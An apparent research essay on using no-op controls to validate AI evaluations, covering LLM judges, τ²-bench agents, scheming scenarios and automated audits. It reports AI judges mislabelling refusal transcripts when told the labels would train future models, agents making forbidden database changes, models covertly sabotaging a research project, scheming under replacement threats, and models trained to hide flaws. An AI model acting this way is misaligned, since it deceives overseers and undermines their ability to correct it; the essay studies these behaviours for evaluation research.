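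The main difficulty is sample size. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2.93% and 2% requires about 4,400 transcripts in each arm. Having people read the 293 flagged transcripts is usually less work, but they won't find the five cases the judge missed.

A second judge can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both have the error rates above and the evaluator counts only transcripts that both flag, 96% of the flags are right, but the share of real cases caught falls to 90%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and two runs of the same judge are far from independent.

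### Forbidden changes in τ²-bench

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that a judge can repeat its mistakes consistently. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version handled customer requests in the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, producing 2,160 episodes. A GPT-4.1-mini judge read each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring of the final database on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed.

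Im paid special attention to forbidden writes, in which an agent changes the database when the rules require it to refuse. In one episode, the agent cancels a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel it. The conversation is polite and ends well, so the judge passes it.

Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand, confirmed 11 forbidden writes, and found 55 episodes correct in every respect. Im then compared several judges with a rule that makes no model call. The rule passes an episode if the task calls for a write and one occurred, or if it calls for none and none occurred. The table adds two trivial judges.

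| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "pass" | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Always "fail" | 0 | 55 |
| The write rule | 0 | 2 |
| The benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

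GPT-4.1-mini with the policy passed every one of these episodes, just as a judge that always says "pass" would. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.63 without the policy and 0.64 with it. An evaluator who tested that judge only on forbidden writes would have found no errors.

The rule could hardly have missed a forbidden write, because Im counted an episode as one only if an unexpected write had occurred, which is exactly what the rule detects. Its low rate of false alarms, two in 55, is better evidence in its favour. The annotators found 53 episodes in which the decision to change the database was wrong in some way, and the rule caught only 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task did call for a write, but the agent made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

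No evaluator did well on the broader question of whether the agent had followed the policy. With the sample weighted to represent all episodes, always answering "compliant" matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, while the four evaluators in the main comparison matched them 59.5% to 67.2% of the time. The two annotators also found this question hard (κ was only 0.31 after a second round), so some of the evaluators' disagreement with the labels may be due to the labels themselves.

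### What a rule can anchor

Rule-based checks cover only part of what evaluators care about. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on behalf of patients, has 210 records of things an agent must not do. A program enforces 76 of them. The other 134 require judgment about the agent's conduct, and the benchmark leaves them out of the score.

A judge could grade those 134, and the 76 could help to test it. If the judge misses violations that a program can detect, there is little reason to trust it on subtler ones. But a judge that catches all 76 kinds of violation may still fail on the rest, which are probably harder, so a rule can disqualify a judge for open-ended work but can't certify one. Im's rule disqualified several judges using only one fact per task, whether a write should occur.

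Rules also need realistic controls. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports on a set of rules that caught every planted fault of four types and none of two others. An additional rule, written after the results were known, caught all 50 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool and gave no false alarms on clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent episodes that the benchmark's checker had passed. Some of those agents may have reached a good result by an unusual route that the clean runs evidently didn't represent.

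### Answers to harmful requests

Matched pairs are already practical for single replies. For the system under test, the no-op is a benign prompt matched to a harmful one, like those Knight and colleagues wrote for FORTRESS. For the judge, it is a deletion test like Fan and Yoon's, in which the evaluator removes the dangerous specifics from a flagged reply and checks that the flag disappears. This test is much safer than one that requires writing more dangerous content.

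The method mainly requires an expert who knows which specifics matter and secure storage for the original replies. The pair does not test how a model responds to persistence. A model can refuse a request, answer its twin and still give in after ten turns with a determined user. Asif and colleagues address this by pairing whole scenarios, and they also return to branch points in a conversation to try alternative interventions. That is slower and brings back the problem of diverging conversations.

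Evaluators should routinely use no-op controls when they make claims about how a model treats a single request, since the controls work well enough for this. The controls also help with claims about resistance to a patient attacker, but they can't replace running the attack.

### Honesty and sycophancy

In honesty tests, the feature that tempts a model to lie is often a single sentence, so it is easy to remove. The best example is a test of judges in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked other models to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

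The prompts differed only in the stated use of the label. In the standard version, developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models not to behave that way, and Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The error rate was 16.7% when developers would instead train against "compliant" transcripts, and 27.8% when no use was stated.

The last version, the control, suggests that about 58 of the 85.6 percentage points depend on the stated consequence. Without it, a reader might attribute all of the 85.6% to a wish to protect the refusals. In most of the remaining errors, the judges used a loophole in the rubric, arguing that a refusal complied with some higher rule. A stricter rubric closed the loophole and lowered Mythos Preview's error rate in the standard version to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused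 to choose.

The effect may differ in size on other topics. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the low error rates they found for other companies' models don't show that those models are more honest. The experiment also shows that benign transcripts are limited as controls for judges, because a judge has no motive to mislabel a transcript in which nothing is at stake. Its accuracy on those transcripts doesn't show how accurate it is when it does have a motive to mislabel.

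For sycophancy, the usual no-op removes the user's opinion or replaces pressure with a neutral message. SayDo has no such control for its pushback. After pushback, models that had declined reversed their decision in 10% of cases in chat and 22% in step-by-step control, and 74% of those reversals followed the first, mildest message. A model that answers inconsistently might change its answer after any second message, even a neutral one such as "Please confirm your decision." Running that message as a control would show how much the pressure itself contributes to the reversals.

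Among open-ended evaluations, no-op controls work best for this kind. They require little more than a second set of runs, the two versions can differ by a sentence, and the correct answer is often the same in both. The controls don't show whether the model believes what it says, so an evaluator needs separate neutral questions to test that, as in MASK.

### Misconduct in staged scenarios

Researchers usually study scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with people's intentions, by inventing a situation that tempts the model to do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. That research relied heavily on anecdotes and attributed human traits to the animals too readily. The obvious improvement is to remove the temptation and see whether the misconduct disappears.

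*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a long-term goal, pressure, hints and oversight can be switched on or off. The five agents tested sometimes schemed even with everything switched off, and adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all of them. The runs with everything off are useful because they show that the goal isn't responsible for all of the misconduct. But they don't show whether the rest is real or an error by the grading model, so someone has to read those transcripts to find out.

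Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it with a goal and a light hint present. This kind of selection can make a control look too good. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and runs each one 20 times, and the true rate of misconduct is 5% in all of them. The version with the most misconduct will typically show three cases, or 15%. If the threat has no effect, rerunning that version without it should still give a rate of 5% on average. Misconduct would then seem to fall by two thirds solely because of regression to the mean.

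Running both arms again after choosing the scenario removes this error. Rerunning them doesn't help if the wording really does provoke the model, but only when the threat is also present. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each change to a scenario on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. They had to change the scenarios because their first versions typically produced no misconduct.

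Järviniemi and colleagues then switched 12 features on or off independently, across 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. The features included a conflict of goals, a threat to replace the model, and strategically irrelevant details such as the date. In 92% of the cases where goal instructions or goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased misconduct. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference. They see this as some evidence that models respond more to the salient parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions, though the models may not have noticed the subtler cues about consequences.

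Even a clear difference between two arms can have an innocent explanation. In one environment, the user asks for an email opposing a purchase, and failing to send it counts as misconduct. The newest Claude models in the study almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was one. Their transcripts show that they often asked the user for clarification first.

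For staged scenarios, controls can show what increases misconduct, and a study without them deserves little weight on that question. Controls can't show how often misconduct happens in ordinary use, because researchers choose the scenarios to provoke it. They also can't settle why a model acted as it did, although they can rule out some explanations.

### Long automated audits

No-op controls are hardest to apply to automated audits. An investigator model generates the questions, follows up on the answers and reports the findings, so every audit is different and nobody can list in advance what counts as a flaw.

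In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created positive controls by training 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden flaws, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its flaw. A judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool.

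These figures would be easier to interpret alongside a trivial baseline, such as an investigator that submits the same ten guesses every time without speaking to the model. Each flaw appears in four models, so if the list covered five of the 14 flaws, it would succeed for 20 of the 56 models, or 36%. It's unclear how many flaws a sensible list would cover, but this would be very easy to check.

The investigator's success also varied widely by flaw. With ordinary chat, it found one model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across four versions of the model, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. An investigator that finds one kind of planted flaw may therefore miss other kinds, including any that arise naturally.

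For a negative control, the investigator should audit the same model without a planted flaw. The ten-guess format forces the investigator to report flaws even if there are none, so this control needs a format that lets it report finding nothing. A "clean" model may have real flaws that nobody planted, so people would have to check each finding before calling it a false alarm.

In an audit, the judge is easier to test than the investigator. Evaluators can take a stored transcript, remove the one exchange that contains the misconduct, and grade both versions. They can also insert a known violation at different points in a long, harmless transcript. Position matters because some systems shorten what the judge sees. In Im's study, a model checked proposed database changes before the agent could make them, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the order's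 status appeared at character 950, and the checker rejected a legitimate change five times for lack of evidence.

The number of runs is another limit. Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models, 20 times each, in one scenario where the model could sabotage a research project it objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly interfered in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did, but with only 20 runs each, their true rates of interference could still be as high as about 15%.

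No-op controls can currently validate parts of an audit but not the whole audit. Edited transcripts can show whether the judge detects what it should, and planted flaws can show whether the investigator finds flaws of a known kind. An audit that finds a problem can still be convincing, because people can read the transcript and rerun the scenario without the trigger. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, so a developer who cites such a result as a sign of safety should also report how often the same investigator found planted flaws.
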